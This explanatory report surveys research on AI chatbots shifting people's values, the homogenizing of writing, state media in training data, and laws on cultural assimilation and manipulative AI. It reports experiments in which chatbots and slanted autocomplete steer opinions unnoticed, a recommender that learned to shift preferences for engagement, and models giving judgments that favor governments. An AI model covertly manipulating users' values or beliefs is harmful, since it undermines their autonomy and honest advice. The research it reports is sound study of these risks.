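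A shift in values that lasts only minutes can still have lasting consequences if people make a decision during it. Suppose a chatbot briefly changes a woman's priorities while she is asking about a job in another city, and she signs the contract that evening. Her old priorities may return by the weekend, but she is already committed. In the new city she will have different colleagues and less time with her family, and ten years of that may change her values more than any conversation could. No experiment has followed people through this process. The effect would be hard to trace back to the conversation, because a survey ten years later would measure values she had acquired from her new life.

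### The same suggestions for Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied a model that had no instructions to persuade. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to draft an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants had autocomplete from GPT-4o, which was given only the topic. The researchers had considered instructing it to make American suggestions, but in a trial run it already did so until the writer supplied some Indian context. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

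With the suggestions, Indian and American essays became more alike. Their average similarity in meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, an effect size of 0.44. The Indians moved towards the Americans' natural way of writing (d = 0.22) more than the Americans moved towards theirs (d = 0.12). These figures come from comparing every Indian essay with every American one on the same topic, which produces thousands of pairs from 118 people. The paper's significance tests treat these pairs as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

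In the essays, one participant who wrote about Diwali, a Hindu festival, without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with her family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had the suggestions, wrote of family gatherings, gifts and a time of happiness and warmth, which could describe almost any festival. Three of the 36 Indians with AI suggestions chose sushi as a favourite food, while none without them did. Even for the emails, which mentioned no food or festivals, a simple program could identify the writer's country 83% of the time without AI suggestions but only 60% with them.

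None of this shows that anyone's values changed. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire only once, to check that the two groups differed to begin with. A woman who lets the software finish a sentence about Diwali may worship as before. The wider concern is that if millions of people describe Diwali as a time of warmth and gifts, a child who knows the festival mainly from such descriptions will learn less about it.

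Other research finds the same loss of variety. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies that compared people doing creative work with and without AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives an average effect of 0.334 towards greater similarity. The effect was strongest when people solved a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It also appeared in essays and artworks from outside the laboratory, and seemed to carry over into later tasks without AI. However, Dolan (2026) notes in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that only a few studies tested either point.

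Using several companies' systems might not restore the variety. Dolan also describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave the same creative tasks to 22 chatbots and 102 people. The chatbots' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did.

People's writing can become more alike without their values becoming more alike. Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' rankings of values, or their advice, converged. Each participant's advice shared more wording with their own chatbot conversation than with someone else's conversation about the same dilemma. A whole group can also move in one direction while its members stay as different from each other as before, so researchers who looked only for growing similarity would have missed the shift towards personal focus.

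### Awareness and warnings

Most people in these experiments seem not to have noticed the influence. The evidence for this is strongest in the autocomplete study, where the researchers asked participants directly. About three quarters of those who saw the slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and most denied that the assistant had affected their thinking.

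Teng and colleagues only asked people how likeable and convincing the chatbot was. The persuasive chatbot and the one making small talk received similar scores, so the researchers concluded that people were unaware of the persuasion. This inference is weak because people can notice that someone is steering a conversation and still like them. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of the chatbot's quality, intelligence and trustworthiness did not reliably predict how far their values had moved, so a company could not rely on satisfaction scores to detect such a shift.

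People may be just as unaware of influence from a friend or a newspaper, and none of these three experiments made that comparison. Legitimacy depends on whether people can do anything about the influence. The case for openness rests partly on the idea that people can discount an influence they know about. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by telling some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased, and telling others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. The researchers had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation. Labels do not seem to help much either. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which messages were just as persuasive when they were labelled as written by AI.

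This weakens disclosure as a protection but does not make it useless. Participants who got the warning still had to write their essay with the assistant, whereas someone outside the laboratory who learns that her email program favors one side can switch the suggestions off. A warning can therefore help people refuse an influence even if it does little for those who keep using the tool. Its value depends on how easy it is to refuse, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that Chrome and Edge, two widely used web browsers, have such suggestions on by default.

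Williams-Ceci suspects that a warning works only if it appears beside the slanted suggestion as people write. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, takes the simpler precaution of writing down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help. There is not yet good evidence for either idea.

### Lasting and fading effects

The results on persistence seem to conflict, because Teng and colleagues found a shift after two weeks and Rahman and colleagues found almost none by the next task. Research on political persuasion has found an intermediate result. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for set positions in conversations averaging nine minutes with British adults. A month later, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

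A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found more fading. The AI's effect on attitudes had shrunk to 14% of its original size when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. One experiment compared Claude with professional fundraisers at raising money for Save the Children. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on whether people chose to give again.

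| Study | What people reported or did | Time until the last measurement | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | General value priorities | One task later | Almost nothing |
| Teng and colleagues | Ratings of particular acts | Two weeks | Most or all, though some would have happened anyway |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Political opinions | One month | 36–42% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | A new donation | About 4.5 months | Nothing detectable |
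| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinions on public issues | Right after writing | Not measured later |

Much of the conflict probably comes from what the researchers measured. Teng and colleagues asked about the same scenes that people had discussed, so participants could remember an argument about the teacher with the ruler, or remember their last answer and want to be consistent. Rahman and colleagues gave people a new dilemma and new questions, so participants had no specific arguments or answers to remember. Their chatbots also hadn't argued for any position. The chatbots may have brought achievement to mind for a while without giving anyone a reason to value it more.

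By that account, reasons affect people for longer than reminders do, and a changed opinion about one case lasts longer than a change in general priorities. Values are general by definition, so Rahman and colleagues' result is more relevant here. But deliberate effort can make a change in general values last longer. They cite a 2014 experiment in which a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others still had a detectable effect after four weeks. The experiment didn't involve AI, but there seems to be no reason a chatbot couldn't lead the same exercise.

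Teng and colleagues suggest that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions wears off within three days. This is weak evidence, because it compares separate experiments with different tasks. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* gave AI and human persuaders the same task and found that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which is a much more modest claim.

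For influence over decades, the important quantity is the part of each shift that never fades, if there is one. In the earlier example, weekly conversations each move someone by 0.01 standard deviations. If 40% of each shift remains after a month and fading continues at the same rate, about a fifth of the accumulated shift disappears each week, and the total levels off at about 0.05. But if a tenth of each shift is permanent, a thousand conversations move that person a standard deviation from where they began. A single follow-up at one month can't distinguish these cases. The 14% that remained in September 2026 might be permanent, or it might have later faded completely.

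### What a study of several years would need

No experiment has measured the effects of years of exposure, partly because chatbots are so new. The longest follow-ups measured how the effects of one brief exposure fade, so they don't show how the effects of repeated exposures add up. Repeated exposure could make people more resistant as they learn a system's habits, or less resistant as they come to rely on it.

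The permanent tenth in the example gives an idea of how large such a study would have to be. It amounts to 0.001 standard deviations a week, or 0.052 in a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups by the usual standard, each group needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people. For a difference of 0.052 that is 5,800 people in each group. After five years the difference would be 0.26, and about 230 in each would be enough. Keeping them for five years would be the hard part, since Teng and colleagues lost six of their 53 participants in two weeks.

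Comparing people who use chatbots with people who do not would no longer work well, because the two groups differ in age and much else, and few people would agree to be chosen at random to give up chatbots for five years. It would be better to give everyone a chatbot and vary its default values. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) used a short version of this design. It randomly assigned people to one of two chatbots with opposed moral outlooks, had them discuss 20 dilemmas with it, and tested them a week before and two weeks after. Any regression to the mean would affect both groups alike, so this design avoids the main doubt about the Hong Kong experiment.

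A longer study would also have to measure general values, behaviour and opinions. Behaviour could include whom people help or what they teach their children. The study would have to take these measurements some weeks after participants stopped using the chatbot, to avoid counting a temporary shift, like the one towards personal focus, as a lasting one. Participants would also influence people in the other group through friends and relatives, which would hide part of the effect. Assigning whole towns or schools to the same version would reduce this problem but require many more participants. Because companies replace their models every few months, someone would also have to keep each version's leaning constant through dozens of updates.

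Secretly giving thousands of people a slanted adviser for five years would itself be cultural engineering, so the researchers would have to tell participants what they were doing. That ruins many psychological experiments, but it might not ruin this one if people who know about a slant shift about as much as people who don't.

A cheaper alternative would be a natural experiment like the one with China's textbooks. If a company changed its chatbot's default values in some countries a year before others, and disclosed what it had changed and when, researchers could compare how people's values changed in each country.

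## What has been observed in AI systems in use

No company is known to have staggered a change in its chatbot's default values in this way. But ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 was an abrupt change with a known date, and researchers have used it as a natural experiment to study how people speak and write. Others have traced where chatbots' political answers come from, or studied which moral judgments people ask chatbots to make for them.

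### Words that spread from ChatGPT into speech

Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". Pew Research Center found that the frequency of a list of such words on web pages rose from about 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026. Chatbots may have written much of that text, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have picked up the words.

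In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched podcasts for words typical of ChatGPT. They have since enlarged the study to 737,083 hours of talk from 824,634 episodes up to April 2026. They dropped monologues and trained a program to recognise unscripted speech from its hesitations and corrections. To identify ChatGPT's typical words, they had OpenAI's models edit human texts and compared how often each word appeared before and after.

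Because words go in and out of fashion anyway, it is hard to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control, which here is the weighted average of words ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids that most closely followed the popularity of "delve" before the release. For example, if the best match was 60% of one word and 40% of another, and these appeared in 2% and 1% of episodes after the release, the prediction for "delve" would be 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 1% = 1.6%. If speakers actually used it in 2.3% of episodes, the excess would be about 44%.

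The comparison words don't need to be similar in meaning to "delve". Close synonyms such as "explore" would be a worse choice, because ChatGPT may have changed how often people say them too. To see how easily chance could produce a gap this large between actual and predicted use, the researchers ran the same procedure on each comparison word, as if it were a word ChatGPT uses unusually often. Only about one in a hundred differed from its prediction as much as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts.

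| Podcasts | "Delve" 13 to 18 months after the release, against the prediction | In the last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| General sample | +9% | −35% |

The early rise in words that ChatGPT favours was largest where speakers were most likely to use ChatGPT, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly, and two clearly declined. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* found a moderate rise in such words in a separate collection of science and technology podcasts.

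Use of "delve" began to fall in mid-2024. By then people had started to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and speakers may have avoided it because of this. OpenAI had also changed its models, which now use the word less than people do. If people had merely stopped picking it up from ChatGPT, its use should have returned to normal. Instead it fell below the predicted level, which suggests deliberate avoidance. But newer models also remove "delve" from texts they edit, so people may now read it less often than they did before 2022. Use of less conspicuous words, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", has remained high.

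An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause such a change. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

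People pick up words from one another to a similar degree, so the chatbot's influence was not unusually strong. Yakura told Scientific American that AI is not special as an influence on behaviour, but that the speed and scale of its introduction are different. The experiment followed the effect for only three minutes, and its participants were native English speakers recruited online.

The podcast study is good evidence that a chatbot can change a habit across part of a population within 18 months, without anyone planning it and mostly without people noticing. That makes the study relevant to values, even though someone who starts saying "meticulous" instead of "careful" has the same values as before.

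### Writing that has become more alike

A population can adopt new words without becoming less varied. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues looked for a loss of variety in over 880,000 texts in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026). They scored the complexity of writing in Reddit stories, local news and computer-science abstracts, and measured the scores' variance (their spread around the average) each month.

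The variance declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release, but it is less clear that ChatGPT was the cause. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before the release and only fell faster afterward. In local news, the amount of AI-written text did not predict later changes in variance. On Reddit it did, but the test allowed for delays of up to 20 months in data that end 24 months after the release. The test also had to estimate about 40 numbers from about 60 months of data, so a chance pattern could easily look like a real one.

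In a second, more direct test, the researchers had three language models rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They summarize the result as a 21–50% reduction in the variance in complexity, although the abstracts became more varied when Llama 3, a model from Meta, corrected their grammar. The 21–50% range describes only what happens to texts when a model rewrites them. It doesn't measure how much the public's writing has changed, though people often quote it as if it did.

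Rewriting also removed clues about the author. Programs that guessed people's politics from their writing scored 0.66 on the originals and 0.59 on the rewritten versions. Random guessing would score 0.49. After rewriting, the programs more often mistook Republicans for Democrats and overestimated authors' ages and the strength of their moral concerns.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that AI may standardise reasoning as well as language. The rewriting test gives little support to the claim about reasoning, because by the researchers' own measure the models hardly changed what the texts meant. Rewriting a Republican's letter so that it sounds like a Democrat's does not change the writer's politics.

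### State media in the training data

A chatbot's behavior depends partly on the text it was trained on, and governments wrote some of that text. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) traces this influence through six studies, five of them about China. The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts articles that newspapers then print, often without naming the source. The researchers combined 530,694 of these articles with 198,872 from an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

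They first compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with the state's articles. That is 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site, so a company that excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

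Companies keep their training data secret, so the second study tested what their models had memorized. The researchers took 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles, gave each model the first ten words and asked it to continue. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases from memory, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of the Chinese web in general.

In the third study, the researchers gave Llama 2, whose training had included little Chinese, further training on scripted articles. After only 6,400 articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The original model had described China as an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the retrained model called it a democracy. Ordinary Chinese web pages and unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics had weaker effects.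 *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, warns that models respond most to their most recent training data. A commercial model already trained on a great deal of Chinese text would probably need far more than 6,400 articles for the same effect.

The fourth study put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared translated pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%. When a language model judged the answers, larger systems showed a stronger tilt than smaller ones from the same company (84.0% for GPT-4o and 72.6% for GPT-3.5). The fifth study found the same tilt with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer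 sites.

The last study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government, compared with their answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. For example, there is much less text online in Turkmen than in Danish. The pattern held when the researchers used Chinese or Spanish for comparison instead of English.

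In all these comparisons, the percentage measures how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much. A model that added one polite adjective to every answer in Chinese could score close to 100%.

By the time the paper came out, companies had retired most of the models in it, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones. According to Good Authority, answers from GPT-5.5 followed the same pattern across the 37 countries and China. *Cross-National Audit*, on the project's website, covers nine newer models. Unlike the paper, it leaves out questions that a model refused to answer, so its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, exclude the 33.6% of questions that the model refused. *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer models complete more of the state's phrases from memory. Part of that rise may come from the new test, which told the newer models to continue the text without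 comment and let them write more.

No other research links state campaigns and AI so closely. Chinese officials scripted these articles for newspaper readers, but their words now shape the answers of American AI systems. Readers of a party newspaper know whose view they are getting, while chatbot users can get the same view with no sign of its origin. The research offers no evidence that governments influenced AI systems deliberately, but now that it has been published, both governments and AI companies can foresee this effect.

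If schools move a minority's children into the majority's language, the children will probably use that language with chatbots too, and may get answers more favorable to the government than they would in their own. Nobody has tested this for Mongols in China or any other minority.

The same route can carry useful information. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health authorities also influence what the models say, which few people would object to. They did not test whether any of the answers changed readers' minds. It seems plausible that some would, since China's new textbooks, which covered similar subjects, changed students' views of their government.

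### Moral judgments that people hand over

People who ask a chatbot whether their husband is treating them badly may not notice that they are asking for a judgment about values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, studied such conversations. It covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

The study counts people as disempowered if their beliefs become inaccurate, if their value judgments stop being authentically their own, or if their actions no longer fit their values. In Anthropic's example, someone deciding whether to quit a job starts to weigh titles and pay above the creative work she really cares about.

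Transcripts seldom show a person's authentic values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could disempower the user. For value judgments, they looked at how much the user let Claude make the judgment for them.

| Level | What the user does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Sometimes asks Claude's opinion on a question of values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
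| Moderate | Regularly lets Claude decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgment to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about 2% of conversations. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 520,000 in which people let it make moral judgments for them to a moderate or severe degree.

Most often, users wanted a verdict on somebody they knew. They asked whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them, and Claude sometimes called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users rarely pushed back. Anthropic stresses that users had asked for these verdicts, so they were not passive victims of manipulation. If people pick up "mug" from a chatbot within minutes, they may pick up "toxic" too, though nobody has tested this. The word "toxic" carries a judgment about how much a partner's faults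 should count.

Anthropic studied its own product, mostly with its own models. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest. The researchers report that over 95% of the second version's ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a rater who called every conversation mild would be within one level of the human on all but the severe ones. The company published its rating instructions and some unflattering findings, but outsiders cannot check the transcripts.

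In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs up more often than average. A company that trained its models to maximise such ratings might therefore encourage people to hand over their judgment. Conversations with this potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers cannot say why, and it may only be that different people were giving feedback.

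The main sample contained no case in which someone's value judgments had demonstrably been distorted. This is weak evidence that no distortion happened, because the method could detect it only if the person recognised the problem and said so in the same conversation. A person whose values had shifted would probably be satisfied with the advice.

The study could also miss the kind of influence that matters most over decades. A conversation counts as harmless if Claude offers several perspectives and helps users clarify their own values. The chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment were instructed to do roughly that, and people who talked to them still briefly gave more weight to achievement and power. If such shifts occur in ordinary use, most of them probably happen in conversations the study would have rated harmless.

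### The case against alarm

Alberto Acerbi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Trento, is among those who doubt that AI will make everyone alike. They argue that people want to be distinctive, so when a style becomes too common, it loses its appeal and some people adopt another. Acerbi knows the opposing view well, having written *Machine Culture* with a group that included Levin Brinkmann and Iyad Rahwan, two of the researchers behind the podcast study.

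The history of "delve" supports him. Speakers took up the word for about 18 months, then used it less than they had before. Fortune (2025) reports that many academics now avoid words associated with AI, and that some students take pride in writing without AI. Chatbots may make an individual style more prized, as factory-made furniture did for handmade chairs. German-American families in Ohio reacted in the same way but more strongly, and they were resisting a law, while people are free to ignore a chatbot.

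But people can only distance themselves from something they have noticed. "Meticulous" never became a joke the way "delve" did, and people still use it more than predicted. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot the same political question in two languages, so few users would notice the slant that Waight and colleagues found. Families in Singapore also gradually switched to English without noticing.

People can also be distinctive in some ways while growing alike in others. Two neighbours might have different tastes in music and clothes, yet both have come to think that grown children owe ailing parents less than their own parents did. Acerbi's argument is about variety, but the people in Rahman and colleagues' experiment moved towards personal focus without losing variety.

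The argument from distinctiveness is therefore stronger for style than for values. It gives good reason to doubt forecasts of a single global culture, but little evidence about whether people will slowly come to care more about achievement or less about tradition.

### The missing measurement

Researchers have measured changes in how people speak and write since 2022. Nobody has shown that AI has caused a lasting change in a population's values. Laboratory studies have found shifts in attitudes, but these either were short-lived or concerned particular acts and issues.

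The podcast study worked because researchers could count thousands of words every month, and ChatGPT didn't affect most of them, so those words could serve as a comparison. Surveys of values have neither advantage. The World Values Survey and others like it ask a limited set of questions in rounds years apart, and chatbots could affect the answers to any of them. Countries where few people use chatbots might serve as a comparison, but they tend to be poorer, and their values may be changing for other reasons. The slow shift in the earlier example would have totaled only about 0.03 standard deviations in the four years since ChatGPT's release, too little for a survey to detect reliably.

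Sourati and colleagues' rewriting test suggests that tracking moral language online, where text is plentiful and dated, is no longer a reliable way to fill the gap. As more people use a model to polish their writing, the public would appear to have stronger moral concerns and more liberal politics, even if nobody's values had changed.

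## What law and company rules allow

Lawmakers and judges have had to decide which ways of changing a people's culture to forbid without measuring how much its values had changed. Their texts record where enough people could agree to draw a line at the time. The drafting debates are also useful because governments argued in them about what they wanted to remain free to do.

### Cultural genocide and the 1948 convention

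Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer, coined the word "genocide" in 1944, and Getty's *Cultural Genocide* also credits him with its cultural component. He believed that a people could cease to exist while its members lived on, if someone destroyed its language, religion and institutions. Gavira Díaz's *The Physical, Biological and Cultural Dimensions of Genocide* describes the three forms Lemkin had in mind. Physical genocide kills a group's members, biological genocide stops them having children, and cultural genocide destroys what makes them a group.

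Lemkin and two other experts helped the UN Secretariat write the first draft of the Genocide Convention in 1947. Under cultural genocide, the draft listed the forcible transfer of children to another group, the exile of people who represented the group's culture, and a ban on its language even in private conversation. The other two experts thought including cultural genocide stretched the idea of genocide too far. A second draft kept it in a separate article, but in October 1948 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 25 to 16 to leave it out.

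The Danish delegate thought it showed no sense of proportion to put gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same treaty. Others said that the protection of minorities belonged in human rights law. Some governments also worried that the article could be used against them. Sweden's delegate wondered whether his country's conversion of the Sámi to Christianity might expose it to a charge of cultural genocide, and Brazil's feared that minorities would use the article to resist normal assimilation. Canada, Norway and Turkey, which had their own assimilation campaigns to defend, voted to leave cultural genocide out, while the Soviet Union voted to keep it in even though it had closed nearly all its churches. The vote is therefore weak evidence of what these governments thought was right in principle.

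The committee later agreed to one exception, according to the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, a history of the treaty. Greece accused communist forces of taking thousands of Greek children abroad during its civil war, and it proposed restoring the forcible transfer of children to the definition of genocide. The committee accepted the proposal by 20 votes to 13.

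A prosecutor still has to prove that whoever moved the children intended to destroy the group, at least in part. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, takes this to mean physical or biological destruction, so intending to make the children forget their culture would not be enough. Opinio Juris' *The Genocide Case Against Putin is Stronger Than You Probably Think* (2025) disputes this and says that supporters of the commission's view have mostly cited the drafting record without examining it. Even on a broader reading of intent, the crime requires someone to take children by force.

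### Meyer v. Nebraska

In 1919 Nebraska banned all public and private schools from teaching in any language but English, and from teaching a foreign language to children who had not finished eighth grade. The next year Robert Meyer, a teacher at a Lutheran school, taught a ten-year-old boy to read from a German book of Bible stories, and a court fined him $25. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Meyer v. Nebraska*, the state argued that children should learn English and acquire American ideals before they met foreign ones.

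The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 1923 by seven votes to two. Justice James McReynolds held that the liberty protected by the Fourteenth Amendment includes a teacher's right to teach and parents' right to hire him. A state may restrict that liberty for a good enough reason, and McReynolds understood why a legislature would want a "homogeneous people with American ideals". But he found no emergency that made a child's knowledge of German harmful, and he held that a state may not pursue even a desirable end by prohibited means. He cited Sparta, which put boys in barracks at the age of seven, and Plato's plan to raise children in common so that no parent would know their own child. He wrote that great men had approved of such measures, but that no American legislature could impose them.

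The Court thus accepted Nebraska's aim but rejected its method. A state could still compel children to attend school, require lessons in English and choose the curriculum in the schools it paid for. Nothing in *Meyer* would prohibit a state from rewriting its public schools' textbooks, as China did, to make pupils think better of the government.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented because he thought reasonable people could differ about the law. He thought it might be sensible to let a child who heard only Polish, French or German at home hear only English at school. But in a companion case decided the same day, he agreed with the majority that Ohio could not single out German. So even the dissenters objected to a law aimed at one group. Neither side said much about what the group as a whole would lose, since the rights in question belonged to a teacher and to individual parents. According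 to the U.S. Reports' *Meyer v. Nebraska*, Meyer's lawyers even complained that the law left private tutors free to keep teaching foreign languages.

### Freedom of belief and minority rights

More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. Article 18 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion and forbids coercion that would impair anyone's freedom to have or adopt a belief of their choice. It also requires states to respect parents' freedom to have their children taught religion and morals according to the parents' own convictions. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, reads "coercion" fairly broadly and includes, for example, making medical care or jobs depend on belief, even if nobody is threatened with prison. But no reading of "coercion" is likely to cover advice that people ask for and enjoy.

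The right to freedom of thought may offer broader protection. In 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed that it includes freedom from "impermissible alteration" of one's thoughts, which could cover hidden manipulation. Lawyers would still have to agree on what makes an alteration impermissible, a question on which philosophers still disagree.

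Under Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may not deny members of ethnic, religious or linguistic minorities the right to enjoy their culture, practise their religion or use their language with other members of their group. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state may also have to protect minorities from private parties, so the article could in principle require a government to restrain a company. But a Sámi teenager who chooses to talk to a chatbot in Norwegian has not lost the right to speak Sámi. The article also does not protect majorities. The committee decided in a dispute over Quebec's shop signs that English speakers could not rely on Article 27 because they were a majority in Canada as a whole. If a whole country's values shifted together, no minority would have a claim under the article.

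Article 8 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) comes closer to covering slow influence. It gives Indigenous peoples a right not to be subjected to forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture. It also calls on states to prevent, and provide redress for, any action with the "aim or effect" of depriving these peoples of their cultural values. Because an effect is enough, the action doesn't have to involve force or bad intentions. An AI system that drew young people away from their community's values could fit this wording, although "depriving" suggests that someone takes the values away, not that people drift from them. An earlier draft named "ethnocide and cultural genocide", but states removed those terms, as they had removed cultural genocide from the draft Genocide Convention in 1948. The declaration applies only to Indigenous peoples and is not a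 treaty.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It covers private companies as well as governments, and it applies even when no force is used. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, its purpose is to protect people's ability to make their own decisions. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that all of the ban's conditions must be met, so a system that does not meet one of them is not banned under this article.

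A hypothetical case shows how hard these conditions are to meet. A million people with an ailing parent ask a chatbot for advice. The chatbot gives slightly more weight to careers than a human adviser would, and the share who decide against caring for their parent rises from 45% to 50%.

To be banned, a system must use "subliminal techniques" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". This is the hardest condition for the example to meet, because the chatbot hides nothing and nobody built it to weaken family ties. "Purposefully" does not quite require a person to intend the manipulation, though. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* accept that a system might learn manipulative techniques during training without its developer wanting them. Carroll and colleagues' simulated recommender, which learned to shift people's preferences because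 this raised engagement, might therefore qualify, but a chatbot whose training data merely contained a lot of career advice probably would not. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, personalised advertising is not manipulative in itself, so tailoring advice to a user would not be enough either.

The techniques must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so the effect is enough even without intent. But the wording comes from EU consumer law, which deals with single purchases, such as a sale made by hiding a fee. Advice that mentions every relevant fact but dwells longer on some would be hard to call an appreciable impairment, even if a thousand such conversations changed what someone cares about.

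The ban also requires that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, so a change in values is irrelevant until somebody acts on it. In the example, 500,000 people decided against caring for a parent, and 450,000 of them would have done so anyway. The chatbot changed the decisions of the other 50,000, but nobody can identify them. For any one of the 500,000, the chance that the chatbot made the difference is only one in ten. A regulator would not have to identify individuals, because the ban extends to groups and to harm that is "reasonably likely". But it would still have to estimate what people would have decided without the chatbot, and nobody has a good method for that.

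The last condition is significant harm, which under the Commission's guidelines means physical, psychological or financial harm. Harm to "another person" counts, so harm to a neglected parent would too. Under the guidelines, it also matters how many people a system affects, whether the effects accumulate and whether they can be reversed. If one in ten of the 50,000 parents went without proper care, 5,000 people would be seriously harmed, so a small average shift in millions of people can meet this condition. But if the same shift only led people to pray less, or to care less about their grandparents' language, it would not count as any of these kinds of harm. To treat it as harm, the regulator would have to decide that the old values were better.

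The condition about techniques is therefore the main obstacle, and the ban applies best to a slant that someone chose and concealed. The slanted writing assistants tested by Williams-Ceci and colleagues come close to that case. Warnings did not reduce their effect, and the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people know about but cannot resist. A company that hid such a slant in a product, and so led people into financially ruinous decisions, could well be breaking the law.

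### Governments that specify an AI's values

China requires generative AI services that are open to the public to uphold "core socialist values", twelve official ideals that include patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies set this requirement in interim measures that were issued in July 2023 and took effect that August. The measures also forbid content that would subvert state power or undermine national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers must test their models on these values using a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable.

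In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on the AI that American federal agencies buy. It requires language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing rules. A vendor that breaks these terms can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

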